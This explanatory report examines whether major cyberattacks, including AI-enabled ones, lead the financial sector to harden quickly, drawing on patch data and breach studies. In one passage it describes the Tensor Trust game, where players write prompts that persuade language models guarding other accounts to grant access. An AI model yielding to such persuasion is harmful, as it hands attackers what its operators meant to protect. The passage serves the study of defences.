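# Do major cyberattacks make a whole sector harden quickly, and would AI-enabled attacks on finance do so?

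## What would count as fast, sector-wide hardening?

Hardening means changing systems so that they are harder to break into or easier to restore after a break-in. Banks, insurers and payment companies are among the most frequent targets of cyberattacks, and after a large attack on one of them, commentators often predict that the rest of the sector will harden quickly. This prediction matters more now that AI can do a substantial part of an attacker's work. Some people expect that a damaging but survivable AI-enabled attack on finance would be a warning shot, prompting institutions to act before a worse attack occurs.

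Institutions can respond to an attack and still fall short of that prediction. They may respond too late, or spend heavily and remain as easy to rob as before. The victim may improve while similar institutions that escaped the attack change nothing. Hardening is sector-wide only if most institutions improve, including those that weren't attacked and those with the weakest defences.

### The stages of an attack

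*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a widely used paper by three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), divides an intrusion into seven steps. The attackers research a target, build a malicious file, deliver it, trigger it, install a lasting foothold, open a channel to control it, and finally carry out their aim. They have to complete every step, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. For a bank, the steps can be simplified to entry, spread, and theft or disruption, with the bank discovering the intrusion somewhere along the way.

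Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which pools records from almost a hundred contributors, covers 1,300 confirmed breaches at financial and insurance firms. Attackers got in through a vulnerability (a flaw in software or hardware) in 22% of them, through phishing (deceptive messages) in 20%, and through abused credentials, such as stolen passwords, in 15%. How attackers got in is the easiest thing for other firms to learn from, because they may run the same flawed software and can install the maker's patch, which removes the flaw, without knowing anything else about the victim.

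Intruders seldom land on the machine they want, so they move from one system to the next, looking for an administrator's password or a route to the payment system. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike that put the average time before this movement begins at 29 minutes. Another bank could learn from this stage which internal barriers failed, but that lesson is less transferable because no two banks lay out their networks alike. Information about the attackers' tools is easier to apply elsewhere. Hutchins and colleagues point out that intrusions are economical only if attackers reuse tools and infrastructure. A server address or malicious file that one bank finds can therefore help another spot the same group.

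Next the attackers send fraudulent payments, copy customer records, or encrypt systems and demand a ransom. Peers can then see which final safeguards were missing, such as a call to confirm large transfers or backups the intruders couldn't reach. Backups deserve particular attention because some ransomware groups now try to destroy their victims' means of recovery, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a yearly review of cases by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant.

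These lessons can't spread until somebody notices the attack. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, and organisations found the first evidence themselves in only 52% of cases. Some espionage groups stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep their system logs for 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, they can no longer work out how it got in or tell their peers.

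Defenders can learn as much from failed attacks as from successful ones. Hutchins and colleagues describe three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders blocked a malicious delivery and found that it contained code exploiting a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers can use before the software's maker has issued a fix. In March the group delivered the same code in a new way, which got past the earlier detections. By June the defenders had protections at several stages of an attack. They could learn this without a successful break-in only because they analysed the failed attempts instead of deleting them.

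### Why one break-in can reach many institutions

Competing banks share much of their technology. Adrian and colleagues list cloud services, operating systems, open-source software, and payment and messaging networks among the shared technologies. Sharing is efficient and sometimes unavoidable, since a payment network is useful only because other banks are on it. But a flaw in shared software exposes every institution that uses it, and a failure at a company that serves many institutions can stop them all at once.

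Regulators have begun to name these shared suppliers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how EU supervisors drew up their list from the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reports that the 19 companies on the list include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and the London Stock Exchange Group.

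Shared suppliers make it harder to separate victims from peers, because a break-in at one supplier can turn hundreds of its customers into victims before any has had a chance to learn from it. Sharing a supplier can also help, because a supplier that fixes its product may protect all its customers at once. But *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin for the central-bank-owned Bank for International Settlements, argues that firms may search too little for flaws, because a firm that finds and discloses one may gain less than the financial system does.

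### Hardening, repeated exploitation and displacement

After an attack becomes public, the victim's peers may harden their defenses. Attackers may succeed again with the same method or through the same kind of weakness (repeated exploitation). They may also switch to a softer target or another method because defenders have secured the first (displacement). One attack can lead to all three outcomes.

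Suppose a hundred banks use the same remote-access gateway, the device through which staff log in from home. In March attackers exploit a flaw in it to enter one bank and steal $40 million. The maker issues a patch within a week, and by the end of May sixty banks have hardened by installing it. Over the summer the attackers use the same flaw to steal $8 million from each of five of the other forty banks, which is repeated exploitation. The following year they call the help desk of a patched bank, pose as an employee with a lost phone, and talk a clerk into resetting a password. This is displacement to another method. If they had moved on to payroll companies instead, it would have been displacement to another target. Counting only patches would make the sector's response look successful even though thefts continued after the patch was issued.

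Protecting some targets does not always displace crime to others. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises a review of 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects. Evaluators who looked for displacement found it in 26% of instances, and in 27% they found that crime also fell beyond what the project had protected. However, most of the guide's examples concern street crime, and it notes that career criminals and people who steal for money are more likely than opportunists to look for new targets. Verizon found a financial motive in 98% of breaches at financial firms, so the 26% figure is probably too low for attacks on banks.

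European payments show hardening and displacement together. EU rules require strong customer authentication, in which payers prove who they are in more than one way. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in December 2025 that the requirement still works against the kinds of fraud it was meant to stop, but that fraudsters increasingly manipulate customers into making the payment themselves (EBA 2025). The total value of fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, while its share of all payments by value held at around 0.002%. The rise does not show that the rule failed. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* makes the general point that a measure should be judged by comparing the harm it prevents with the harm it causes elsewhere.

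### How fast is fast?

A sector's response is fast if it arrives before attackers use the same method against many more institutions. This definition follows from Hutchins and colleagues' argument that defenders make attacks harder when they put countermeasures in place faster than attackers change their methods. The time available depends on the attack. The sector may have months to respond to a fraud that takes months of preparation inside each bank, but only hours if a program can exploit a flaw across the internet. A bank can also respond in time by disconnecting the vulnerable device instead of patching it.

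Other firms in a sector often start late. According to Kutscher, attackers in 2025 first exploited a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch was released. The median organisation in Verizon's data then needed 43 days to deal fully with a flaw that attackers were known to be using.

The online game Tensor Trust provides an unusually complete record of a race between attackers and defenders. Players write instructions for a language model that guards their imaginary bank account, and try to persuade the models guarding other accounts to let them in. Each victim can read the exact text of the attack. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that victims who reused a successful attack against other players did so quickly, with 81% of the reuse over two weeks occurring on the first day. When the owner of a breached account came back within a week, a changed defence was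 in place within a day in 62% of cases. But owners came back after only 27% of breaches. A bank won't abandon its accounts as a player might, though it may well own servers that nobody has looked at in years.

Fast hardening must also reach the institutions that lag behind the typical bank. Aldasoro and colleagues observe that a defender must protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one viable way in. Across a sector, attackers can therefore target the institutions that respond last.

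### What can be measured

Hardening means that institutions become harder to attack, and no single number measures this. An institution that announces a security programme has not yet paid for it, and may go on to buy the wrong thing. Compliance with a rule is stronger evidence, as is a signed attestation, which is a formal statement that the institution has specified security controls. But a compliant institution can still be easy to rob if those controls do not cover the route that attackers take.

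| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remediation rate | How many institutions have removed a known vulnerability from their systems, and how soon | Intruders who got in before the fix; entry by phishing or stolen passwords |
| Security controls in place | Whether institutions have protections such as two-step login or separate backups | Whether the protections work and cover every system |
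| Money lost to the same method | Whether the method still pays | Displacement; losses that victims keep quiet; attackers who stop for other reasons |
| Time until a rule binds | How soon institutions are obliged to act | Voluntary action before the deadline; whether obeying the rule makes anyone safer |

Remediation rates are the most precise of these figures but also the narrowest. Exploited vulnerabilities account for 22% of initial entries in the financial-sector breaches Verizon recorded, so a sector that patched everything instantly would still be exposed to the methods attackers use most of the time.

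A fall in losses to a single method can overstate how much a sector has hardened. In the invented example, the gateway flaw cost the banks $80 million in the first year. Suppose that in the second year it costs them $5 million, while the help-desk trick costs them $70 million. Losses to the original method have fallen by 94%, but total losses have fallen by only 6%. Attacks can also decline even when defenders have done nothing. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) studied the effects of a police operation against services that flood websites with traffic for a fee, and found that the volume of attacks recovered in about six weeks. A drop measured in the third week could easily have been mistaken for evidence of better defences.

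The date on which a rule starts to bind can be hard to pin down, as with Britain's regime for suppliers shared by many financial firms. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began to monitor the risk in 2017. In 2021 it warned that reliance on a few cloud and other critical providers could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators gained more direct oversight. The government announced its plan in 2022 and obtained the necessary law in 2023, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). The detailed rules came into force on 1 January 2025, but they applied to no company until the Treasury designated one. It designated the first four (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle) in July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The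 law therefore came two years after the 2021 warning, and it took another three years for any company to have a duty to obey the rules.

### What would have happened anyway

Even if every measure improves after an attack, the attack may not be the reason. Financial firms were already spending more on security each year, and regulators usually had rules in preparation. In Kutscher's figures, the share of organisations that found the first sign of an intrusion themselves rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2025, but this doesn't show that any particular large attack in 2024 caused the rise.

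Hardening should be measured against the same sector in a world where the attack never happened. Nobody can observe that world, so researchers look for a group that followed the same trend but had less reason to react. Chen and colleagues found that after a breached player changed a defence, attacks of the kind that had beaten it succeeded 22% of the time, down from 52%. Against other defenders, the same kinds of attack succeeded 25% of the time before the change and 26% after it, so they had not become less effective in general. The result concerns victims, not peers, because only the target could read the attack in its history. A study of banks still needs the same design, comparing peers that had reason to learn from an attack with institutions that had less reason.

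*SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of attempts to quantify cyber risk, shows that simple correlations between security and harm produce spurious results. A large bank attracts more attacks and also buys more protection, so spending and break-ins can rise together even when the protection works.

The most direct evidence of hardening would be a growing number of failed attacks, but few of these are publicly recorded. A bank has little reason to publicise an intrusion that it stopped, and attackers, as Aldasoro and colleagues remark, do not report on themselves. Breach counts therefore don't show what share of attacks succeed, since fifty break-ins could come from a hundred attempts or ten thousand. Verizon also cautions that differences in reporting requirements affect how each industry appears in its data. If regulators respond to an attack with a new duty to report, the sector may seem to suffer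 more breaches even as it becomes harder to attack.

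## How quickly do organisations fix a flaw that everyone has heard of?

Unfixed machines are easier to count than failed attacks, which rarely leave a public record. For some flaws, researchers can test servers across the internet every day. After a famous flaw or attack, the number of vulnerable machines usually drops quickly at first, then stalls before it gets close to zero. This suggests that publicity alone is not enough to make organisations harden.

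### The remediation curve

A remediation curve plots the share of systems that are still vulnerable against the number of days since the flaw became public. The simplest version assumes that organisations fix a constant fraction of the remaining systems each day. The share left after t days is then

share left = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life, the time it takes for the number of vulnerable systems to halve. With a half-life of 30 days, half the systems are vulnerable after 30 days, a quarter after 60 and an eighth after 90. After a year only about one in 4,600 would be left.

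Real curves have a much longer tail. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) draws on more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations, where each record is one flaw on one machine. It counts time from when the US cybersecurity agency CISA adds the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used. The table gives the shares for 2025 and the half-life that the formula implies for each interval.

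| Days since CISA listed the flaw | Share still open | Half-life since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 68.1% | – |
| 28 | 35.0% | 22 days |
| 91 | 20.6% | 82 days |
| 182 | 13.4% | 147 days |
| 364 | 9.0% | 317 days |

Between days 280 and 364, the open share fell only from 9.7% to 9.0%, which implies a half-life of more than two years, compared with 22 days in the first month. At the first month's rate, almost nothing would have been open after a year.

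A curve can bend like this without any team slowing down. Laptops that update themselves overnight drop out of the count within days, so the machines left are increasingly old servers with no clear owner and systems that the business won't let anyone restart. An average over all machines is a poor measure of how quickly these get fixed, yet they are the ones an attacker will find in month six. Qualys uses the figures to promote the automated patching it sells, but its customers already pay somebody to scan for flaws, so organisations that don't may well do worse.

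### Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014 the OpenSSL project disclosed a flaw in its software, which a large share of websites used to encrypt their connections. Anyone could send a malformed request and read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or the private key the site used to prove its identity.

In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues tracked the response by scanning the million most popular websites. They sent an empty request that vulnerable servers answered and patched ones ignored. Their first scan took place two days after disclosure, so they had to estimate how many sites were vulnerable at the start from the software the sites were running. They estimated 24% to 55% of the sites that offered encrypted connections. The upper figure counts every site that ran affected server software with the faulty feature switched on. The lower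 figure counts only sites that also offered other features introduced in the same version of OpenSSL.

Two days after disclosure, 11% were still vulnerable, and almost two months after disclosure, 3% were. These figures imply that the vulnerable share halved in one to two days at first, then about every 30 days on average over the next eight weeks, with most of that later progress in the first two weeks. Popular sites patched fastest, and all of the top 100 had done so within 48 hours. The true shares were probably a little higher throughout, because the scanner sometimes recorded a server that failed to answer in time as safe.

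Although patching started quickly, it was still too slow for many sites. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign that anyone had exploited Heartbleed before it became public, but attempts began less than 24 hours afterwards and eventually came from almost 700 sources.

Patching did not protect a site if an attacker had already copied its private key. The site also needed a new key and a new certificate, the digital document that proves its identity. Of the sites that were still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, although 73% of vulnerable servers were patched in that time. Of those that did replace them, 14% reused the old key and so gained nothing. Owners of the more expensive "extended validation" certificates, which banks often bought for their stricter identity checks, did somewhat better. Even so, *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations*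 found that weeks later they had not replaced 67% of their vulnerable certificates and had not revoked 88%.

Two other findings help explain the tail. The first is that ten networks, nearly all belonging to hosting or cloud providers, contained more than half of the vulnerable servers on the internet but under 9% of all servers offering encrypted connections. When a few of these companies patched their machines on 22 and 23 April, the share of vulnerable servers across the internet fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day.

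Durumeric and colleagues also tested whether notifying operators increased patching. Three weeks after disclosure, they began writing to the operators of the remaining vulnerable servers, in two waves so that the second could serve as a comparison group for the first. Notification raised patching by 47%. Hardly anyone who ran a server can have missed the news about Heartbleed by then, so many operators apparently hadn't realised that one of their own machines had the flaw.

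### WannaCry and NotPetya

Researchers announced Heartbleed before criminals had used it. In 2017 a destructive attack served as the warning about a different flaw, and another attack used that flaw within seven weeks.

Microsoft issued the patch, for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files, on 14 March. A month later a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit (code that uses a vulnerability) apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency. On 12 May a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to copy itself from machine to machine, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries, and British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. Microsoft released patches even for versions of Windows that it had stopped supporting years earlier. On 27 June a program called NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue,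 spread through companies around the world.

By the half-life formula, if organisations had patched with a 30-day half-life, about 26% of machines would still have been unpatched when WannaCry struck and 9% when NotPetya did. That would be progress, but a company that had patched 99% of its 5,000 computers would still have had 50 on which the exploit worked.

NotPetya also needed much more than EternalBlue. Its creators, whom the US and British governments identified as Russian military hackers, first broke into the maker of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and hid their code in an update that customers then installed. Once on a machine, NotPetya collected passwords from memory and used them, with Windows' own administration tools, to log in to other machines, including those with the patch. It could infect machines for which it had no password by using EternalBlue or a related exploit,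 but only if they lacked the patch.

A company could therefore have patched every computer in May and still have lost its network in June, so NotPetya is weaker evidence that firms ignored WannaCry than it first appears. Patching would have blocked one of the ways NotPetya spread, but firms also needed to limit what a stolen administrator's password could open. The attack forced the shipping company Maersk to reinstall thousands of servers and tens of thousands of PCs. The White House later put the worldwide damage at around $10 billion.

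### Equifax and Log4Shell

While companies were dealing with the Windows flaw, attackers were inside Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus. They had entered through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building websites. Its developers had published a fix on 7 March 2017, and the US government alerted Equifax the next day. On 9 March, Equifax's security staff told colleagues to install the fix within 48 hours. Nobody installed it on the website where customers disputed errors in their credit records, and a scan a week later failed to find the vulnerable software there. From mid-May to the end of July, the attackers stole personal details of about 147 million people.

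Equifax knew about the flaw, considered it urgent and ordered a fix, but it had no reliable list of where it was running Struts. The same problem can slow a peer that reads about the breach and decides to act. Some evidence suggests that many organisations didn't act at all. In May 2018, eight months after Equifax announced the breach, Fortune reported that thousands of organisations were still downloading versions of Struts with known flaws, based on records from the software company Sonatype. A download doesn't prove that anyone put the software on a public website, but these downloads suggest that many organisations were not rushing to remove it.

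Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021, caused the same problem as the Equifax flaw on a much larger scale. It was in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record events. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text, for example by typing the line into a chat window. Programmers had built Log4j into thousands of commercial products, often inside other components, so many organisations had to ask every supplier whether its product contained the flaw and then wait for a new version. The first fix was incomplete, and the developers released three more versions before the end of the month.

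The response to Log4Shell was probably as energetic as any in the history of computer security. CISA ordered US federal agencies to deal with their internet-facing systems before Christmas. The security company Tenable found that the vulnerable share of the machines and other assets it examined fell from 10% in December 2021 to 2.5% by October 2022, halving roughly every five months. But 72% of organisations still had at least one vulnerable asset. In 29% of cases the flaw had come back after a complete fix, as can happen when someone reinstalls an old program.

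A US government panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, concluded in July 2022 that vulnerable copies of Log4j would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. It also found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. Rapid work on the most exposed systems may have helped, but the board had no reliable count of attacks to test this.

### ICBC and the race that should have followed

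On 8 November 2023, ransomware disabled systems at the US brokerage arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), the world's largest bank by assets. The brokerage settled US government bond trades for other firms, and it could no longer connect to the settlement systems. Staff reportedly sent settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. The brokerage temporarily owed the bank BNY Mellon $9 billion, and its Chinese parent had to cover the debt. Other dealers rerouted their trades, and the Treasury market as a whole kept working.

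According to press reports and outside researchers, the attackers came in through a NetScaler, a remote-access gateway made by Citrix. It had a flaw nicknamed Citrix Bleed because, like Heartbleed, it leaked the contents of memory. The leaked memory could include the token that identifies a logged-in user, so an attacker could take over the session without a password or a second login step. Citrix released a patch on 10 October, 29 days before the attack. Patching did not cancel tokens that attackers had already stolen, so administrators also had to end all open sessions, a step as easy to miss as replacing a certificate after Heartbleed.

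The attack hit a well-known bank and disrupted the market on which much of finance depends. It had a known cause and an available fix. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) quotes Marcus Murray, founder of the Swedish security firm Truesec, who predicted that the attack would "make large banks around the globe race to improve their defences, starting today."

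It is hard to say whether they did. Banks don't publish how long they take to patch, and there appears to be no public measurement of large banks' defences before and after November 2023. Some large banks may have checked every Citrix device that week. The public evidence is incomplete, and much of it concerns smaller institutions.

Within three weeks of the ICBC attack, ransomware struck Ongoing Operations, a technology supplier to US credit unions, causing outages at about 60 of them. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont reported that this company, too, had left a NetScaler unpatched against Citrix Bleed. If he is right, the same flaw disrupted dozens of financial institutions after the ICBC attack had made news around the world.

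Citrix patched two more NetScaler flaws in January 2024. Tenable (2025) used its own data to calculate each industry's average time to fix them, for Verizon's report of that year. Consulting was the fastest, at 160 days, so finance took at least that long. These flaws were less alarming than Citrix Bleed, since one required the attacker to log in first and the other only let an attacker knock the device offline. A few very late fixes can also raise an average considerably. Even so, five months is slow for a product that attackers had just used to get into ICBC.

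Finance did much better on a flaw in Palo Alto Networks' remote-access software, which attackers were exploiting in 2024 before a patch existed. Banks, financial firms and insurers took an average of 45 days to fix it, while most industries took over 100. This may reflect the predicted race, but it could equally reflect the larger security budgets that banks had before the ICBC attack in November 2023. Telling which would require figures for finance from before that attack. Response times in Tenable's data also vary widely by flaw. Even the slowest industries fixed one flaw in Fortinet's management software within about a week on average, while the fastest industry needed more than 260 days for a pair of flaws in Ivanti's remote-access products. The product and the difficulty of the fix seem to matter at least as much as the industry.

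A closer test came in June 2025, when Citrix patched another NetScaler flaw that leaked memory and could expose session tokens. Researchers called it Citrix Bleed 2. Attackers were using it before the end of the month, and in July CISA gave federal agencies one day to fix it. By then the security company Imperva had counted more than 11 million attempts to exploit it, nearly 40% of them aimed at financial firms. In August the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation that scans the internet, still found more than 3,300 vulnerable devices. Citrix's customers in general had therefore not fixed the flaw quickly, even though it was a near-copy of a notorious one in the same product. Shadowserver's count does not show how many of the devices belonged to banks, so we can't tell from it whether large banks had learned from ICBC.

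### Where patching stands now

Organisations appear to be falling further behind, according to the broadest recent figures. Verizon reports that they fully fixed 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

Verizon's full report, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026), describes the 43-day median as the time "for a vulnerability to be fully patched by detection". The median must cover only completed fixes, because organisations fully fixed only 26% of their KEV flaws and a median over all of them would require at least half to be fixed. The typical KEV flaw still had no complete fix when the data ended.

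The comparison with the previous year is also shaky. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) gives the 32-day median for edge devices, the firewalls and remote-access gateways between an organisation's network and the internet. GreyNoise's (2025) summary of the same report gives a median of 38 days for all KEV flaws. If the new figure covers all KEV flaws, the delay grew by five days, not eleven. The fall from 38% to 26% doesn't have this problem, since GreyNoise also gives 38% as the share for all KEV flaws.

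Qualys recorded much more progress, with 91% of instances closed by the end of the observation period. The two sets of figures are compatible if Verizon counts a flaw as fully remediated only once an organisation has removed it everywhere. If a bank fixed a flaw on 990 of 1,000 machines, Qualys would then record 99% of instances as closed, while Verizon would not count the flaw as fully remediated. The results also depend on the data used. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that more than half of the affected assets remained unfixed in nearly every product category.

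All three companies agree that there was more to patch. CyberScoop reports that the median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 KEV flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11. Applying the overall remediation rates to those numbers gives about four complete fixes in each year. This estimate is rough, because the rates cover the whole group and not the median organisation, but it is consistent with staff fixing as many flaws as before while the list grows. The incidents and flaws in Verizon's data mostly predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, which is expected to add to the workload, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

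Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, makes the same case from Qualys' data. The median time to close a single instance of a flaw stayed at nine days, but the number of instances grew by 78% in a year. The share still open after 28 days fell from 45% in 2022 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 35% in 2025. The median looks steady partly because Qualys leaves out instances that nobody has closed. There were 47 million of those at the end of the 2025 data, up from 11 million a year earlier, and including them would make the response look slower. Organisations did learn to patch known threats faster in the years up to 2024, but a larger volume of flaws then undid much of the gain.

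Verizon's summary gives no patching times for finance. In that sector, 22% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, compared with 31% across all industries. Faster patching could explain the difference, but so could the large number of criminals who find it easier to trick a bank's staff or customers. The 45-day average for the Palo Alto flaw is a more direct measure of patching speed, but it covers only one flaw in one company's data.

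## Do companies strengthen their defences after a peer is breached?

Patching records show how long organisations take to fix a flaw, but not what prompted the fix. A bank that fixed its Citrix gateway in December 2023 may have been reacting to the attack on ICBC or doing routine maintenance. To find out whether attacks change behaviour, researchers in economics and accounting follow companies before and after a breach. They have learned a fair amount about victims, which tend to buy more protection afterwards. They know much less about peer institutions, the similar organisations that were not breached, although sector-wide hardening depends mostly on them.

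### Separating the effect of an attack from the general trend

Suppose that ransomware victims own an average of four security products before the attack and seven products three years later. The attack need not explain all three of the new products, because companies everywhere were buying more security software. A method called difference-in-differences subtracts the general trend, using similar companies that escaped:

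effect = (victims after − victims before) − (others after − others before)

If the others went from four products to six, the estimated effect of the attack is one product (3 − 2 = 1). The two groups don't have to start at the same level, because only the changes count. But the method assumes that without the attack both groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can check that directly, so researchers usually look at whether the groups were changing at the same rate before the attack.

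In a study of victims, the "others" are usually the victims' peers, so the formula subtracts anything the peers learned. If the general trend accounts for only one new product, and the peers bought their second because they had heard about the attack, then the attack caused victims to buy two products and peers to buy one. The formula still gives one for the victims and cannot detect the peers' response. Measuring what peers learn requires another comparison group of companies that had less reason to react.

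### What victims do

*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) examined 102 US organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020. The study paired each with an organisation of similar size, in the same narrow line of business, that had reported no attack. A commercial database listed the security products each organisation had in 2018 and 2022. The last column below applies the formula to the averages.

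| Average per organisation | Victims, 2018 → 2022 | Others, 2018 → 2022 | Difference in changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core categories covered, out of 4 | 1.31 → 1.91 | 1.41 → 1.37 | +0.64 |
| All categories covered, out of 12 | 1.87 → 4.31 | 2.01 → 3.59 | +0.86 |
| Security products | 2.43 → 6.51 | 2.46 → 5.11 | +1.43 |

The four core categories are firewalls, controls on who can log in to what, protection for individual computers, and systems that collect and analyse security logs. Victims' coverage rose by an average of 0.6 of a category, equivalent to three in five victims adding one. The margin of error around the difference of 0.64 runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in the total number of products is not statistically significant.

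The other organisations doubled their number of products and spread into new categories, but none of that net expansion was in the core four. They were in the same industries as the victims and had reported no attack, so they count as peers, and their flat core coverage is evidence against the idea that peers rush to harden. The evidence is weak, though, because Hajizada and colleagues chose these organisations for their industry and size, not because they had heard of the attack. A manufacturer in Ohio may know nothing about ransomware at a similar firm in Oregon.

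The data have other weaknesses. The two snapshots are four years apart, so we can't tell whether a victim acted within a month or after two years, or whether the groups were already diverging before 2018. The database also changed how it classified products between the snapshots. Hajizada and colleagues argue that the change applied to both groups equally, which is reasonable as long as the groups were buying similar things. They acknowledge that the database may be missing some products. A listed product may also be badly configured, or missing from the server an attacker finds. Still, earlier work by three of the same researchers and a colleague found that firms with more security products were less likely to suffer a breach later, so the purchases probably help.

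Victims also moved towards the largest security vendors and those selling several kinds of product. This may make sense for each victim but leave more companies dependent on the same suppliers. Hajizada and colleagues report that no vendor is among the five largest in more than one core category, which they find somewhat reassuring, but their list puts IBM in the top five in two.

Breached companies also hire more staff. Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied job advertisements in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (2022; final version 2025). After a breach, companies were about two percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job. The average company was willing to spend an extra $61,961 a year on wages for security, public relations and legal staff combined, which might not pay for one experienced security engineer. The public relations staff often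 came first. Companies that received more public attention were more likely to look for security staff, so publicity seems to affect victims' actions as well as their public statements. An earlier version, *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021), also used breaches that did not involve a cyberattack to check whether the hiring was a response to hacking.

Company accounts show much larger changes, but they are harder to interpret. In *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026) compared US public companies hit by 338 incidents with similar companies for a year after disclosure. After data breaches, victims' liabilities rose by up to about 13% relative to the comparison group, and their assets rose too. The researchers conclude that companies borrowed to pay for repairs and better systems. Some of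 the money may have gone there, but a security upgrade can hardly account for the whole increase, which would be $258 million for a company with $2 billion of liabilities, especially as inventories also rose.

After ransomware attacks, Mutallimov and colleagues found lower earnings and no comparable increase in liabilities or assets. This seems to conflict with Hajizada and colleagues' finding of new products at ransomware victims. But a few security products cost too little to stand out in the accounts of a company worth billions, and victims may have bought them after the first year. Public bodies may also respond slowly. Celeny and colleagues describe a study by Jensen and Paine in which municipalities' IT spending increased over the two years after an attack.

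Most breaches are much smaller than the ones in these samples, and most victims of small breaches don't increase their budgets. Shaikh and Siponen (2023), in *Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance*, used 722 responses to a British government survey from 2018 to 2020. Each organisation described its most disruptive breach of the past year and what it had done to prevent another. Only about 4% said they had increased cybersecurity spending. The typical breach had cost roughly £1,000. The odds of an increase rose by about 27% with each step up a twelve-step scale of breach costs, from under £100 to over £5 million.

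That estimate is based on roughly 30 organisations that reported an increase, and the survey did not follow the same firms from year to year. Shaikh and Siponen also report that cost mattered more when an outsider had discovered the breach, although this result is not significant on the usual two-sided test. The 4% figure leaves out some hardening, because a firm can change its settings or train its staff without raising its budget.

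Companies can spend more on security without making the changes that prevent breaches. *Learning from Digital Failures?* (2020) covers 8,760 US public companies from 2005 to 2016 and, unusually, tests whether the victims' responses prevented further breaches. After a breach, companies became more likely to replace their chief technology officer and to sell subsidiaries unrelated to their main business. Replacing the technology chief had no significant effect on later breaches, but selling subsidiaries reduced them, perhaps because the company could then standardise its systems or because it had fewer places to break into.

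### What peers do

The most direct evidence on peers comes from company audits. Ashraf (2022), in *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance*, found that unbreached companies later reported fewer material weaknesses in their internal controls after a peer suffered a data breach. A material weakness is a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the company's accounts could go unnoticed. The result also held for IT-related weaknesses alone. Companies were also more likely to have a cybersecurity expert in top management after a peer's breach.

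The article's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Suppose that six companies in a hundred would normally report a material weakness, and that only four do after a peer's breach. That would be a fall of one third. Even if the other 94 companies had all replaced their firewalls, the measure could not register any improvement in them, because they had no material weakness to remove.

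It is also debatable whether a material weakness is a good indicator of poor security. Some controls protect against both accounting errors and attacks. If a former employee's login still works, or if too many people can alter payment records, either a dishonest accountant or a thief can exploit the gap. Rosati and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber security Incidents and Audit Quality*, mention some evidence that companies are more likely to have to correct their accounts in a year when they suffer a breach. But auditors look at the systems that produce the accounts. They may have no reason to examine a customer-complaints website like the one through which attackers entered Equifax, or to check how quickly the company patches its remote-access gateway.

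A study of auditors makes the link to security more convincing. *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2025) examines auditors who improved their testing of clients' IT controls, either after the US audit regulator found fault with their work or after a breach at another client. These auditors' clients became significantly less likely to suffer a data breach. Because the auditors improved for reasons outside the client, the result is hard to explain by security-minded companies choosing better auditors. Liu suggests a reason in a 2023 working paper. Companies increasingly run their accounting and other systems on connected technology, so a better check on one can help protect the other.

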